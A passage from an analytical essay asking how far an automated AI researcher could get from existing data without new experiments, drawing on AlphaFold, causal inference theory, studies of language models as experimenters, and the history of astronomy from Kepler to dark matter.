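One reader of the story asked for a proof of concept, and in 2009 a LessWrong contributor suggested a program written by Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson at Cornell University. The program used measurements of moving devices, such as pendulums, to find equations for quantities that stay constant, such as energy. The contributor guessed that this took the program minutes or hours, and thought a person would need years to do it by hand.

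Silas Barta, another contributor, replied that people had done most of the thinking in advance. The Cornell team gave the program positions and velocities instead of raw video, so it already had the few variables that mattered. They used heavy parts and short recordings, which made air resistance negligible, and told the program to look for constants. Barta compared this to supplying 89 of the 90 binary digits of the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when the machine finds the last one. Yudkowsky called the result "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it didn't support his claims about superintelligence.

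Barta argued that people took so long to discover the laws of motion partly because air hides them, and that the laws show up clearly only in planets, dense objects and vacuums. His point applies to noisy systems in general. When many variables interact, there may be no clean case to observe unless somebody creates one. Laboratories exist largely to create such cases. The contributor expected the program to cope with air resistance if it also had the air's temperature and velocity. Barta answered that a person would still have to realise these were worth measuring.

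The Cornell data also came from an experiment, since the team chose the devices and set them moving. An AI laboratory's logs similarly record labelled settings and scores from runs that people designed, so much of the preparation would already be done for an automated researcher. However, the logs would also reflect earlier researchers' opinions about which settings were worth changing.

### AlphaFold

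AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is a much better test. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. Kelly had mocked the idea that an AI could work out protein folding within hours. Jumper, Evans and colleagues write in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that laboratories had determined the structures of about 100,000 unique proteins, each of which took months to years of work. Decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, according to Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* (2021).

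DeepMind entered AlphaFold in CASP, a competition to predict protein structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error in 2020 was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Rothman (2023) recounts in *Starting at Go* that an earlier version won in 2018 with a median error of 6.6. The improved version takes about a minute to predict the structure of a protein with 384 amino acids. By 2022, its database held 214 million predicted structures, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (2024).

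AlphaFold achieved this with data that already existed. The team trained it on laboratory structures released by April 2018 and gave it access to billions of protein sequences, which biologists had collected for many other purposes. Amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together as the protein evolves, so a program can compare versions of a protein from many species to infer which parts are close to each other.

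Jumper and colleagues also used the laboratory structures twice. They trained a first model on them, had it predict shapes for about 356,000 sequences, and then trained a new model from scratch on a mixture of confident predictions and real structures. The new model was considerably more accurate, without any further laboratory work. This is a good example of what Soares and Yudkowsky mean by thinking harder about existing data.

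The laboratory structures were very expensive, however. Scientists had been producing them since the 1950s and collecting them in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, since the 1970s. *Impact*, a page by RCSB PDB, which helps run the archive, cites a 2017 estimate that replicating the archive would cost $12 billion. The archive has grown since, and at an average of $100,000 per structure, replicating it would now cost over $20 billion. At the same average, producing 214 million structures in the laboratory would cost about $21 trillion. AlphaFold's predictions aren't all as reliable as experiments, but the comparison shows how much an expensive set of old experiments can yield.

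The Protein Data Bank may even have held enough structures long before anyone could analyze them well enough to use them this way. A team that later rebuilt AlphaFold achieved high accuracy with training sets as small as 1,000 experimental structures, as long as they were diverse, and the archive had reached 10,000 by 1999. The rebuilt version also benefited from two more decades of sequencing, faster chips and better learning methods, so the result doesn't show that someone could have built AlphaFold in 1999.

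AlphaFold does less well where existing data are thin, and its accuracy drops substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 known relatives. Some proteins can switch between shapes, and Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, attribute some of its successes with these to its training data, which is less impressive than working out the second shape from general principles. Human Progress' *Drug firms are building their own version of AlphaFold* reports that a later version, AlphaFold 3, has too few examples of proteins interacting with drugs. The companies plan to add thousands of their own unpublished structures. Some gaps may therefore not require new experiments, because the data already exist in private hands.

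Experiments were also still needed to check the predictions. CASP could confirm AlphaFold's accuracy only because laboratories had just solved the same proteins independently. Laboratories have kept solving structures since then, and the archive still grows by nearly 10% a year, according to RCSB PDB. Rothman compares AlphaFold to Kepler's laws, which predicted the planets' orbits before Newton explained them. AlphaFold doesn't give scientists general principles of how a protein folds, but its prediction of the final shape is enough for someone who needs only that.

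AlphaFold reduced the need for experiments in biology, but building it still took experiments in AI. One version took about 11 days to train on 128 processor cores, and the team trained others for ablations. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, recalled that after the team abandoned its first design, results got worse for six months to a year before they got better. All the protein data were available throughout this time, but the engineers still had to train networks and compare them to find out which learned best from the data. An automated AI researcher would have to do the same.

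### Old data for new methods

Davidson takes an intermediate position in Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (September 2026). He mainly discusses data as the material that models learn from, rather than as evidence about which research ideas work. Sceptics had argued that AI progress can't accelerate without rapidly growing amounts of training data. Davidson replies that algorithmic progress reduces the need for data as well as compute. Researchers also don't need new training data for each experiment, because they can train a hundred experimental models on the same text.

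This removes one obstacle to running experiments, but it doesn't make them unnecessary. Researchers still have to train the hundred models, and Davidson agrees that running more experiments has required more compute.

Davidson's argument about learning algorithms gives more support to the use of existing data. A network trained to play chess is bad at Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero can master both games. The transformer was developed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. An AI looking for a method that learns from few examples could develop it on digital tasks for which data already exist, then check it on other digital tasks and a few physical ones. The AI would still need data about each new job, but no more than a person needs. Davidson estimates that if 1,000 people in a job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, the AI would have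 about 300 years of experience to learn from.

Existing data are much less useful for techniques that AI has yet to invent. Today's models understand transformers because people have written millions of posts, tutorials and programs about them. When an AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist, so its successors may be worse at working with the new technique than with the old one. Davidson calls this a "paradigm tax". The inventor could write up its discovery, but a few papers won't be enough as long as models need many examples to learn a concept. It would have to generate many varied examples, and models often learn less from AI-written text than from human writing.

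Data quality raises a similar problem. Laboratories can currently improve their training data by filtering out bad text or paying experts to demonstrate their work. Once AI is better than the experts, it has to produce better examples itself. Davidson thinks this is possible because it is often easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it. But in AI research, checking an answer may require a training run.

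He concludes that data shortages will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it, and would be surprised if they made it take more than twice as long. His reasoning is that the shortages make every step harder by roughly the same proportion. Suppose each step would otherwise take half as long as the one before:

| Step | No data shortage | Every step takes 50% longer | Slowdown factor starts at 1.5 and doubles at each step |
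|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 18 months | 18 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| 3 | 3 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 4 | 1.5 months | 2.3 months | 18 months |

If the slowdown is constant, the explosion takes longer but still accelerates, whereas a slowdown that doubles at each step removes the acceleration. The slowdown could grow if each new technique had less in common with existing writing. Davidson expects it to shrink instead, because an AI that can master unfamiliar concepts from little material would no longer be held back. That is plausible, but he supports it with reasoning and analogies rather than measurements of how well models learn techniques missing from their training data.

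He is more worried about the period before the explosion, when AI still has to learn to do AI research as well as people. Training on one kind of task still seems to give only limited improvement on others. If that continues, laboratories may have to create data for most parts of the research process. They have plenty of code to train on but, as Reed also argued, far less material that teaches judgement about research.

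## What can and cannot be learned from data without intervening

Kelly and Yudkowsky disagree partly about whether existing data contain the answers to scientific questions. Mathematicians can settle some of this by proving what a reasoner with unlimited records and time to think could learn from a given kind of data.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three layers, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining.

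| Layer | A question about a training method |
|---|---|
| Seeing | How often do projects that use the method succeed? |
| Doing | How often would projects succeed if somebody made them all use it? |
| Imagining | This project failed without the method. Would it have succeeded with it? |

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference between seeing and doing with two rolled dice, of which only the sum and the difference are recorded. Anyone who sees a sum of 2 knows that both dice show 1, so the difference must be 0. But if somebody intervenes by writing down 2 as the sum whatever the dice show, the difference is 0 only one time in six.

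In another of their invented examples, the same confusion could kill people. Of the patients who take a drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if a health official gave the drug to everybody, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. The drug helps people who have a natural resistance to the disease and harms everybody else. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, which only resistant people have in this example, so it mostly goes to people it helps.

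Bareinboim and colleagues prove that data from one layer almost never settle all the questions of the next, meaning that a causal system picked at random has zero probability of being an exception. Between seeing and doing there are no exceptions, because for every system there is another that produces identical records but responds differently when somebody intervenes. No amount of computation can tell the two apart from the records alone.

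Under the theorem, an analyst can still learn about causes from observation, but has to add assumptions, for example about which variables can influence which. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure that takes a question, a set of assumptions and some data, and returns whether the assumptions and data are enough to answer the question.

Experiments have a similar limit. Suppose that in a randomised trial, half the treated patients survive and so do half the untreated ones. The treatment might do nothing, or it might save half the patients and kill the other half. A treated patient who died might therefore have died anyway or might have lived without the treatment. No trial can show which is true, because researchers can't go back and withhold the treatment from the same patient. AI researchers can often make the equivalent comparison by restarting a failed training run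 from the same random starting point, changing one component and seeing whether it fails again.

### A useless method that looks good

In an invented example, large laboratories tend to try a new training method and small ones mostly don't. The method is useless, since projects succeed 70% of the time at large laboratories and 30% at small ones with or without it.

| | Projects with the method | Successes | Projects without it | Successes |
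|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large laboratories | 80 | 56 | 20 | 14 |
| Small laboratories | 20 | 6 | 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 62 | 100 | 38 |

Adopters succeed 62% of the time and others 38%, so the method seems to add 24 percentage points. The difference arises only because most adopters work at large laboratories. An analyst who has recorded laboratory size can correct for it with the adjustment formula:

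P(*y* | do(*x*)) = Σ P(*y* | *x*, *z*) × P(*z*), summed over all values of *z*.

Here *y* is success, *x* is whether a project uses the method, and *z* is the size of the laboratory. do(*x*) means that somebody imposes the choice of *x* on every project. The analyst takes the success rate for each size of laboratory and weights it by that size's share of all projects, which is one half for each. With the method, the result is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 50%. Without it, the sum is the same, so the estimated effect is zero. The misleading 62% comes from weighting by the adopters' own mix of laboratories, 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2.

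The formula gives the right answer only if three conditions hold. First, the analyst must have measured every common cause of adoption and success. Second, *z* must contain only variables that the method can't affect. If a method helped by freeing up compute for more experiments, adjusting for the number of experiments would hide its benefit. Third, each kind of laboratory needs some projects with the method and some without. If every large laboratory had adopted it and no small one had, the formula would require success rates that nobody had observed, as with the missing models in the compute-or-recipe puzzle.

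If nobody had recorded laboratory size, only the totals of 62 and 38 would remain. Those totals are consistent with the method being useless and size explaining the whole difference, but also with the method adding 24 points. Collecting more records of the same kind would make the wrong estimate look more certain. With 200 projects, a standard 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 11 to 37 points. With 20,000 projects in the same proportions, it runs from about 23 to 25. Both intervals exclude the true value of zero.

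### Structures that fit equally well

Even when analysts have measured every relevant variable, they may be unable to tell which causes which. Suppose that laboratories with good reputations tend to have strong staff, and laboratories with strong staff tend to get good results, but that reputation and results are unrelated among laboratories with equally strong staff. This pattern could arise because reputation attracts strong staff, who then produce good results, or because good results attract strong staff, who then improve the laboratory's reputation.

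Bareinboim and colleagues give a pair of models with this structure that produce the same observations. If each link holds nine times out of ten, 82% of laboratories with good reputations get good results in both models. But if a publicity campaign gave a laboratory a good reputation, its chance of good results would be 82% in the model where reputation comes first and 50% in the model where results come first. Anyone deciding whether to pay for the campaign needs to know which model is right, but can't find out from observational data on these three variables.

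Dates help to identify causes, because an effect can't come before its cause. But people act on what they expect. A laboratory may buy chips before a breakthrough because it expects one, and the records will then look as if the chips had produced it.

Observational data can sometimes reveal the direction of causation. If two factors are unrelated in general but related among cases with the same outcome, the simplest explanation is that both influence the outcome. For example, skill and luck may be unrelated among all research teams, but among the teams that succeeded, the less skilled ones will tend to have been luckier. This inference assumes that opposite influences don't cancel exactly and hide a connection.

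### A million researchers

Forecasters also ask about conditions that nobody has observed, such as a laboratory with a million automated researchers. Suppose records of laboratories with up to 5,000 researchers show that output grows with the square root of their number, and that there is no confounding. The pattern might continue indefinitely, or growth might stop at 10,000 researchers because the laboratory runs out of chips for their experiments. The records fit both possibilities equally well, but output with a million researchers would be ten times as high in the first case as in the second.

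Small experiments share this problem. A laboratory could randomly assign projects to teams of 100 or 1,000 automated researchers and measure the effect of the larger team without confounding, but it would still have to extrapolate to a million researchers. The philosophers Currie and Levy, whose views Boyd and Matthiessen discuss in *Observations, Experiments, and Arguments for Epistemic Superiority in Scientific Methodology*, argue more generally that if scientists have to change an object to control it, and it then represents their real target less well, they lose some of their ability to confirm hypotheses about that target.

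But experimenters can extend the range of the data on purpose. They can go from 1,000 researchers to 10,000 and check whether the pattern holds, whereas an analyst has to wait until somebody does. They can also imitate conditions they can't yet create. If the number of chips per researcher is what matters, a laboratory could imitate a million automated researchers sharing all its chips by giving 1,000 of them a thousandth of the chips. This works only if nothing else important, such as the difficulty of coordinating researchers, changes between 1,000 and a million.

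### How many experiments it takes

A few well-designed experiments may be enough when observation isn't. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, consider *N* variables, any of which might influence any other. If researchers can randomise any number of variables in each experiment, they can find the whole causal structure with log₂ *N* + 1 experiments, rounding log₂ *N* down to a whole number. In the worst case, they need that many.

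For eight variables, the formula gives four experiments, one of which consists only of observation. Researchers who randomise one variable at a time may need seven.

Researchers can number the eight variables in binary, from 000 to 111. In the first experiment they randomise the four variables whose first digit is 1, in the second those whose second digit is 1, and in the third those whose third digit is 1. Any two numbers differ in at least one digit, so for every pair of variables, the researchers randomise one and leave the other alone in at least one experiment. If the two still vary together, the randomised one influences the other. But randomising a variable hides whatever normally influences it, and the researchers randomise variable 111 in all three experiments, so they also need to observe the variables once without randomising any.

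No experiment in this plan depends on the result of another, so a laboratory with enough compute could run all of them at once. This weakens the claim that experiments must be run one after another, at least when researchers already know which variables to study.

The theorem depends on strong assumptions, however. Each "experiment" must include enough trials to measure every dependence exactly, so it could take a great many training runs. Eberhardt and colleagues also assume no hidden common causes, no bias in which cases enter the data and no feedback, but an intelligence explosion is a feedback loop. Researchers could remove the loop by treating capability in each month as a separate variable, though this would add many variables. For systems with hidden common causes, Eberhardt and colleagues conjecture that 2 log₂ *N* experiments are enough, which would be six for eight variables.

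### What a better analyst can add

In the training-method example, an analyst who overlooks laboratory size will report a benefit of 24 points, while a better analyst who accounts for it will use the same records to show that there is no benefit. Greater intelligence can therefore be very useful when the important variables are already in the data but nobody has thought to use them. A better analyst may also think of new explanations and work out which new observation would distinguish between them.

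Better analysts may also notice natural experiments that others have missed. Mikhalevich's *Intervention and Experiment* discusses the physician John Snow, who investigated cholera in 19th-century London. Using information that was available to anyone, Snow mapped the affected households and found that infections followed the water supply. In one of his investigations, the source was a company whose water was contaminated upstream. Which water a house received had little to do with its residents' class, so Londoners had in effect been assigned to clean or dirty water almost at random.

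AI laboratories may also have accidental experiments in their logs. If a scheduling program breaks ties at random when two teams want the same chips, its records contain small, unplanned randomised trials. An automated researcher with time to read millions of log entries might be good at finding them.

When the data can't determine an effect, an analyst can still give a range for it. Suppose again that nobody recorded laboratory size. Half of all projects used the method and 62% of those succeeded, which is 31% of all projects. The other half never tried it, so with the method they might all have failed or all have succeeded. If every project had used the method, the success rate would therefore have been between 31% and 81%. If no project had used it, the same reasoning gives a rate between 19% and 69%. The effect could be anything from a loss of 38 percentage points to a gain of 62.

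That range is too wide to be much use, but plausible assumptions narrow it:

| Assumption | Possible effect, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −38 to 62 |
| The method never turns a success into a failure | 0 to 62 |
| Adopters' projects were at least as promising as the others, with or without the method | −38 to 24 |
| Both | 0 to 24 |

The last range includes the true effect, which is zero. Readers can see which assumptions the range depends on and can reject it if they find those assumptions implausible. Epidemiologists use related methods to work out how much hidden confounding could have distorted a result.

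### Learning to experiment from records

Existing data can also teach a system how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained an AI agent to imitate records of an expert's experiments, without the agent running any itself during training. In each record, the expert faced five variables with unknown connections, changed each one in turn to see what happened, and then used the results to maximize a chosen variable.

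In every training record, variable D had no influence on variable E. The researchers then tested the agent on new systems in which D was the most important influence on E. The agent experimented, discovered the connection and did almost as well as possible. Its choices matched the expert's strategy much better than they matched rules based on correlations. In a harder version with ten variables, of which five mattered in any one case, the agent learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations it had never seen.

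Lampinen and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four written examples of a similar task. It could apply the strategy to a new kind of cause only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

This doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, because the records contained the results of experiments and the agent still had to intervene when it met a new system. Lampinen and colleagues point out that experimental results in a paper are still experimental when somebody else reads them. The internet contains many accounts of experiments, so a language model trained on it has learned from experiments as well as observation. For AI research, this suggests that an automated researcher could learn from old logs which experiments to run, and so need fewer of them. But Lampinen and colleagues used small systems without feedback, and they expect agents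 that also practise actively to develop more reliable strategies.

Later tests of stronger models gave mixed results. *CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put language models in a simulated laboratory and asked them to predict a crystal's resonance frequency. The models received earlier measurements and could change some properties of a second crystal that followed the same hidden rules. Each task had new rules, so memorised facts were no help. The researchers scored the predictions. They also scored the models' accounts of what influenced what, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalised missing and invented links.

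| GPT-5.2 (high setting), six variables | Correct predictions | Score for causal structure |
|---|---|---|
| Observation only | 92% | 0.47 |
| Observation and intervention | 80% | 0.80 |

The experiments were necessary for learning what to change, but anyone who only wanted predictions would have been better off without them. Records of well-chosen interventions did not fully replace the experiments either. With these records, GPT-5-mini, a smaller model, improved to 90% correct predictions on tasks with four variables, but its causal explanations got worse.

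The models also stopped intervening too soon. They typically left about half of their permitted interventions unused, and when they failed, their final explanations contradicted their own data. Adding a single step in which the model checked its explanation against the data improved its reasoning and, without any additional experiments, raised accuracy on the four-variable tasks from 48% to 60%.

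*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with 306 adults. Participants had to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, the machine switched on only when all the right objects were on it together. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69% identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's tests and results. Each watcher saw the same data as the person who had chosen the tests, so missing information can't explain the difference. How much people learn from records may therefore be a poor guide to how much a better reasoner could learn from them.

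GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials of the harder version, compared with 34 of the 51 people who chose their own tests. The weakest model did so only once. Samiei and colleagues conclude that language models don't consistently benefit from choosing their own tests and still lag behind the best humans. But they selected the best humans from those who got everything right, so it is fairer to compare how many tests GPT-5 and these people needed. When GPT-5 succeeded, it used about 10 tests on average, while the best humans used between 8 and 9.

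### Do experiments confirm hypotheses better?

Philosophers disagree about whether experiments provide better evidence in principle or are just more convenient. Boyd and Matthiessen reject several arguments that experiments are superior. Currie and Levy argue that experimenters can isolate an object, change only the property they care about and repeat the procedure as often as they like. This gives them plenty of detailed, relevant data, whereas natural experiments rarely repeat.

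Okasha, another philosopher, bases his argument on probability. Suppose the hypothesis is that every model trained in a certain way learns arithmetic. Someone who comes across a model that was trained that way and can do arithmetic discovers both facts at once, which doesn't necessarily make the hypothesis more likely. An experimenter first trains a model that way and then tests its arithmetic. If the model passes, the hypothesis must become more likely, because the test could have refuted it.

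Boyd and Matthiessen reply that a careful observer can do the same thing. An analyst could select published models by training method and only then look up their arithmetic scores. Okasha accepts that organised observation works, but calls it a rudimentary experiment. Boyd and Matthiessen answer that if it counts as an experiment, the benefit doesn't come from physical manipulation. They add that clumsy manipulation can itself introduce confounding, and that some objects are best left alone. Dian Fossey watched gorillas without interfering because interference would have changed the behaviour she wanted to study.

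They also draw on the philosopher James Woodward, who argues that any process can count as an intervention if it changes one variable and affects the outcome only through that variable. Such processes can occur naturally, and analysts with enough background knowledge can recognise them in observational data. This is consistent with the hierarchy theorem, because the background knowledge provides the necessary assumptions. Experimenters still have an advantage, because someone who assigns a treatment at random knows how it was assigned, while an analyst has to argue that nothing else influenced the assignment and may be wrong.

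Mikhalevich argues that control makes a study an experiment, whether that control comes from a researcher's intervention, from chance or from later analysis. She writes that John Snow's cholera results would have been the same if he had deliberately piped contaminated water to randomly chosen houses. In her view, the advantages of intervention are practical, but in AI research practical advantages affect how fast the field can progress.

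## Astronomy, a science that cannot experiment on its objects

Astronomers can't move a planet or make a star explode, but they have learned a great deal about causes. Their record is therefore a good test of how much we can learn from observation alone. According to Boyd and Matthiessen, the philosopher Ian Hacking wrote that "astronomy is not a natural science at all", because astrophysicists can't create the phenomena they study.

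In 1600 Johannes Kepler began working with Tycho Brahe, who had spent more than 20 years measuring the positions of planets by eye. Kepler tried to describe the orbit of Mars with circles, but his best attempt missed some of Brahe's positions by eight arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Brahe's measurements were accurate to about two arcminutes, so Kepler gave up on circles. If Brahe's errors had been four times as large, Kepler would have had no reason to look further. In 1609 he published his finding that Mars moves in an ellipse.

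*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) points out that Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits almost perfectly but didn't explain why planets follow them and were no help with other problems. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explained the orbits and also applied to other problems. The law states that two bodies attract each other with a force proportional to the product of their masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Newton published it in 1687, 78 years after Kepler published his ellipse. He also relied on laws of motion that Galileo and others had developed partly through experiments on moving objects on Earth.

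### Two unseen planets

In 1821 Alexis Bouvard published tables predicting the positions of Uranus, but the planet soon deviated from them. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law of gravitation was right and that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. He calculated the unseen planet's orbit and sent its expected position in a letter to Johann Galle in Berlin. Galle found Neptune on 23 September 1846, the night he received the letter, within one degree of the predicted position.

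Astronomers had recorded Neptune many times before its discovery without realising that it was a planet. James Challis, who was searching for it in England, saw it in August 1846 but didn't recognise it. Galle recognised it more quickly because his assistant, Heinrich d'Arrest, suggested comparing the sky with a recent star chart. The old records were of little use until astronomers had calculated where to look.

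Le Verrier also studied Mercury. In 1845 he predicted when it would begin to cross the face of the Sun and was 18 seconds off, while the standard Berlin tables were 77 seconds off (Laskar 2017, *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune*). But in 1859 he reported that Mercury's perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, was moving around the Sun faster than Newton's law allowed. He put the excess at 38 arcseconds a century, which later astronomers corrected to 43. At that rate, the excess would take about three million years to add up to a full circle.

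Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, known as Vulcan, but this time nobody could confirm it. *Prehistory of Transit Searches* (2018) mentions a list of supposed sightings of such objects crossing the Sun between 1761 and 1865. According to *The History of Astrometry* (2012), Le Verrier died in 1877 still convinced he had detected a second planet. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) calculates that Vulcan would have needed 1.6 times the mass of Mercury to cause the excess. A planet that large would have been about as visible as Mercury, and people might have seen it in antiquity.

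Le Verrier reasoned the same way about Uranus and Mercury. Each planet had strayed from its predicted path, which meant either that an unseen body was pulling on it or that Newton's law was wrong. The old records fitted both explanations, and only new observations could show which was right. Galle could check the Neptune prediction in one night. Vulcan would have been hard to see in the Sun's glare, so each failed search left some doubt, and Vulcan's supporters could always suggest a different size or orbit.

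### Mercury and the eclipse of 1919

Albert Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 with his general theory of relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. According to the theory, a planet's perihelion advances on each orbit by an extra angle of

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)).

Here *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* the mass of the Sun, *c* the speed of light, *a* half the length of the ellipse and *e* a measure of how elongated it is. For Mercury, the angle is 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit. Mercury completes about 415 orbits a century, so it adds up to 43 arcseconds.

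Astronomers had already measured every quantity in the formula, so Einstein couldn't adjust any of them to get the right answer. But a supporter of Vulcan could choose a mass and distance for the planet that would produce almost any excess. The match with Mercury was therefore strong evidence for relativity, even though the data were old. The same data had counted against an earlier version of Einstein's theory, which gave only 18 arcseconds.

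Soares and Yudkowsky argue on the website for If Anyone Builds It that these data already showed careful thinkers that Einstein was right. In their view, people insist on new observations because they are prone to hindsight bias and sometimes cheat, and a better reasoner wouldn't need that rule. They say eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new data, that the delay didn't hold up any real progress, and that the result "accorded precisely" with the theory.

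The new test was whether the Sun bends starlight. General relativity predicts that light grazing the edge of the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds. Einstein had earlier predicted half as much, 0.87, a value that the British astronomer Arthur Eddington called Newtonian. During a total eclipse, astronomers can photograph stars close to the Sun and compare their positions with photographs taken at night. Eddington and Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, organised expeditions to two places for the eclipse of 29 May 1919. Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, gives their results and those of a team that remeasured the surviving photographs in 1978:

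| Instrument | Bending measured in 1919 (arcseconds) | Remeasured in 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| 4-inch lens, Sobral, Brazil | 1.98 | 1.90 ± 0.11 |
| Wide-field lens, Sobral | 0.93 (rejected) | 1.55 ± 0.34 |
| Wide-field lens, Príncipe, off West Africa | 1.61 | Photographs apparently lost |

The rejected result was close to the smaller prediction, and some later writers accused Eddington of throwing it out to help Einstein. Kennefick finds that Dyson, who was sceptical of relativity, almost certainly made that decision. The lens had lost focus during the eclipse, which may have changed the scale of the photographs. A slight enlargement moves the stars outwards, much as bending does, so the two effects can be confounded. Astronomers can separate them because bending moves the stars nearest the Sun most, while enlargement moves the farthest ones most. But the Greenwich team had measured these photographs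 in only one direction, which made the change of scale hard to estimate. If they assumed that the scale hadn't changed, they got 1.52. The 1978 team measured the same photographs, by then 59 years old, in both directions and got 1.55.

The 1919 results counted strongly against the smaller value, but they were not precise. Given its later error estimate of 0.18, the 4-inch result was about six standard errors above 0.87 and just over one above 1.75. Eclipse measurements had hardly improved by the 1970s, and precise confirmation came from radio telescopes. The wait was shorter than Soares and Yudkowsky say, since Einstein finished the theory only four years before the eclipse. It was eight years only if counted from the earlier version, which predicted the wrong amount of bending.

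Mercury's orbit didn't convince most astronomers of general relativity before 1919. Some resistance had little to do with evidence. Rudolf Moritz, a London barrister who had studied relativity, complained that the mathematics was "too beastly for words". But there was also evidence against the theory. It predicted a small shift in the colours of sunlight, and two leading observers, Charles St. John and John Evershed, thought their measurements contradicted this. Eddington, who favoured relativity, called the contradiction "rather a severe blow" in December 1918. St. John changed his mind only after the 1919 eclipse results, and Dyson still wanted to repeat the test at the eclipse of 1922.

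Soares and Yudkowsky are right that the evidence from Mercury deserved more weight than most people gave it. But the data available in 1918 conflicted, and a careful thinker would have had to work out that the measurements of sunlight were misleading. They also suggest that a more capable civilisation could have tested relativity sooner by observing black holes or putting clocks on satellites, but those tests would also have required new observations.

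### Supernovae and dark matter

In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. They had expected to measure how quickly gravity was slowing it. Both teams used type Ia supernovae, exploding stars whose true peak brightness is nearly the same after correcting for how quickly they fade. The dimmer such a supernova looks, the farther away it is. Its light also shifts towards red as space stretches, which shows how much the universe has expanded since the explosion. The team led by Brian Schmidt and Adam Riess found that the distant supernovae were on average 10% to 15% farther away than they would be in a universe with little matter and no acceleration. They therefore looked about 17% to 24% dimmer, since brightness falls with the square of distance.

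Dust could also have dimmed the supernovae, or they might have been fainter in the distant past. Astronomers could check these explanations through observation alone. Ordinary dust reddens light, so they compared the supernovae's colours. The Hubble Space Telescope later found supernovae from a time when the expansion was still slowing. These were brighter than they would have been if dust or a steady change in supernovae had caused the dimming. Measurements of the faint radiation left over from the early universe also supported acceleration, but its cause is still unknown.

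Dark matter remains an open question after more than 90 years. In 1933 Fritz Zwicky noticed that galaxies in a cluster moved too fast for the gravity of the visible matter to hold them together. In the 1970s Vera Rubin and Kent Ford found a similar problem within single galaxies. If most of a galaxy's mass *M* is near its centre, material at distance *r* should move at a speed of √(*GM*/*r*), so material four times as far out should move half as fast, but the speed stays roughly constant. Either galaxies contain a great deal of unseen matter, or gravity works differently at such distances. Astronomers had faced the same choice with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury. Most astronomers now favour unseen matter because it also explains several other observations, but nobody has yet detected a particle of it.

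### Old records and new instruments

These cases differ in how long they took and in what new observations contributed:

| Problem | Time taken | From existing records | From new observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orbit of Mars | 9 years from Kepler's start with Brahe | The ellipse | Little |
| Uranus's stray motion | 25 years from Bouvard's tables | Where to look for Neptune | The planet itself |
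| Mercury's excess motion | 56 years to Einstein's theory, 4 more to the eclipse | Strong support for relativity | A test of a different prediction |
| Accelerating expansion | About 10 years from the start of the first search | Nearby supernovae for comparison | The distant supernovae |
| Dark matter | More than 90 years so far | Signs of missing mass or a wrong law | No decisive answer yet |

Only Kepler got nearly the whole answer from existing records, which Brahe had made with the best instruments of his time. In the other cases, old data revealed the problem or narrowed down the possible answers, and new observations often decided between them.

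However, astronomers spent much of the time waiting for ideas. They knew about the excess in Mercury's orbit for 56 years before anyone explained it, while Galle checked Le Verrier's calculation in one night. Faster thinkers might have explained Mercury's orbit considerably sooner, although Einstein also drew on laboratory studies of light and electricity, some of them done after the excess was reported in 1859. Faster thinkers would still have had to wait for the next eclipse, and the supernova teams would still have needed large telescopes and sensitive electronic cameras.

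### Why observation works in astronomy

Planetary orbits have few important causes. The Sun contains more than 99.8% of the mass of the solar system, so a planet moves almost as it would if the others weren't there, and astronomers can treat the other planets' pull as a small correction. Le Verrier even worked out the mass of Venus from its effect on Mercury, and by Laskar's figures, his estimate was within 5% of the modern value.

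The laws also stay the same. For his first theory of Mercury, Le Verrier used observations going back to 1697, which were still useful because gravity hadn't changed. Astronomers can measure positions precisely enough to detect even small errors in a theory. Nobody chooses a planet's orbit, whereas AI laboratories give more chips to projects they expect to do well. Astronomers miss faint objects more often than bright ones, but they can often estimate how much this distorts their results.

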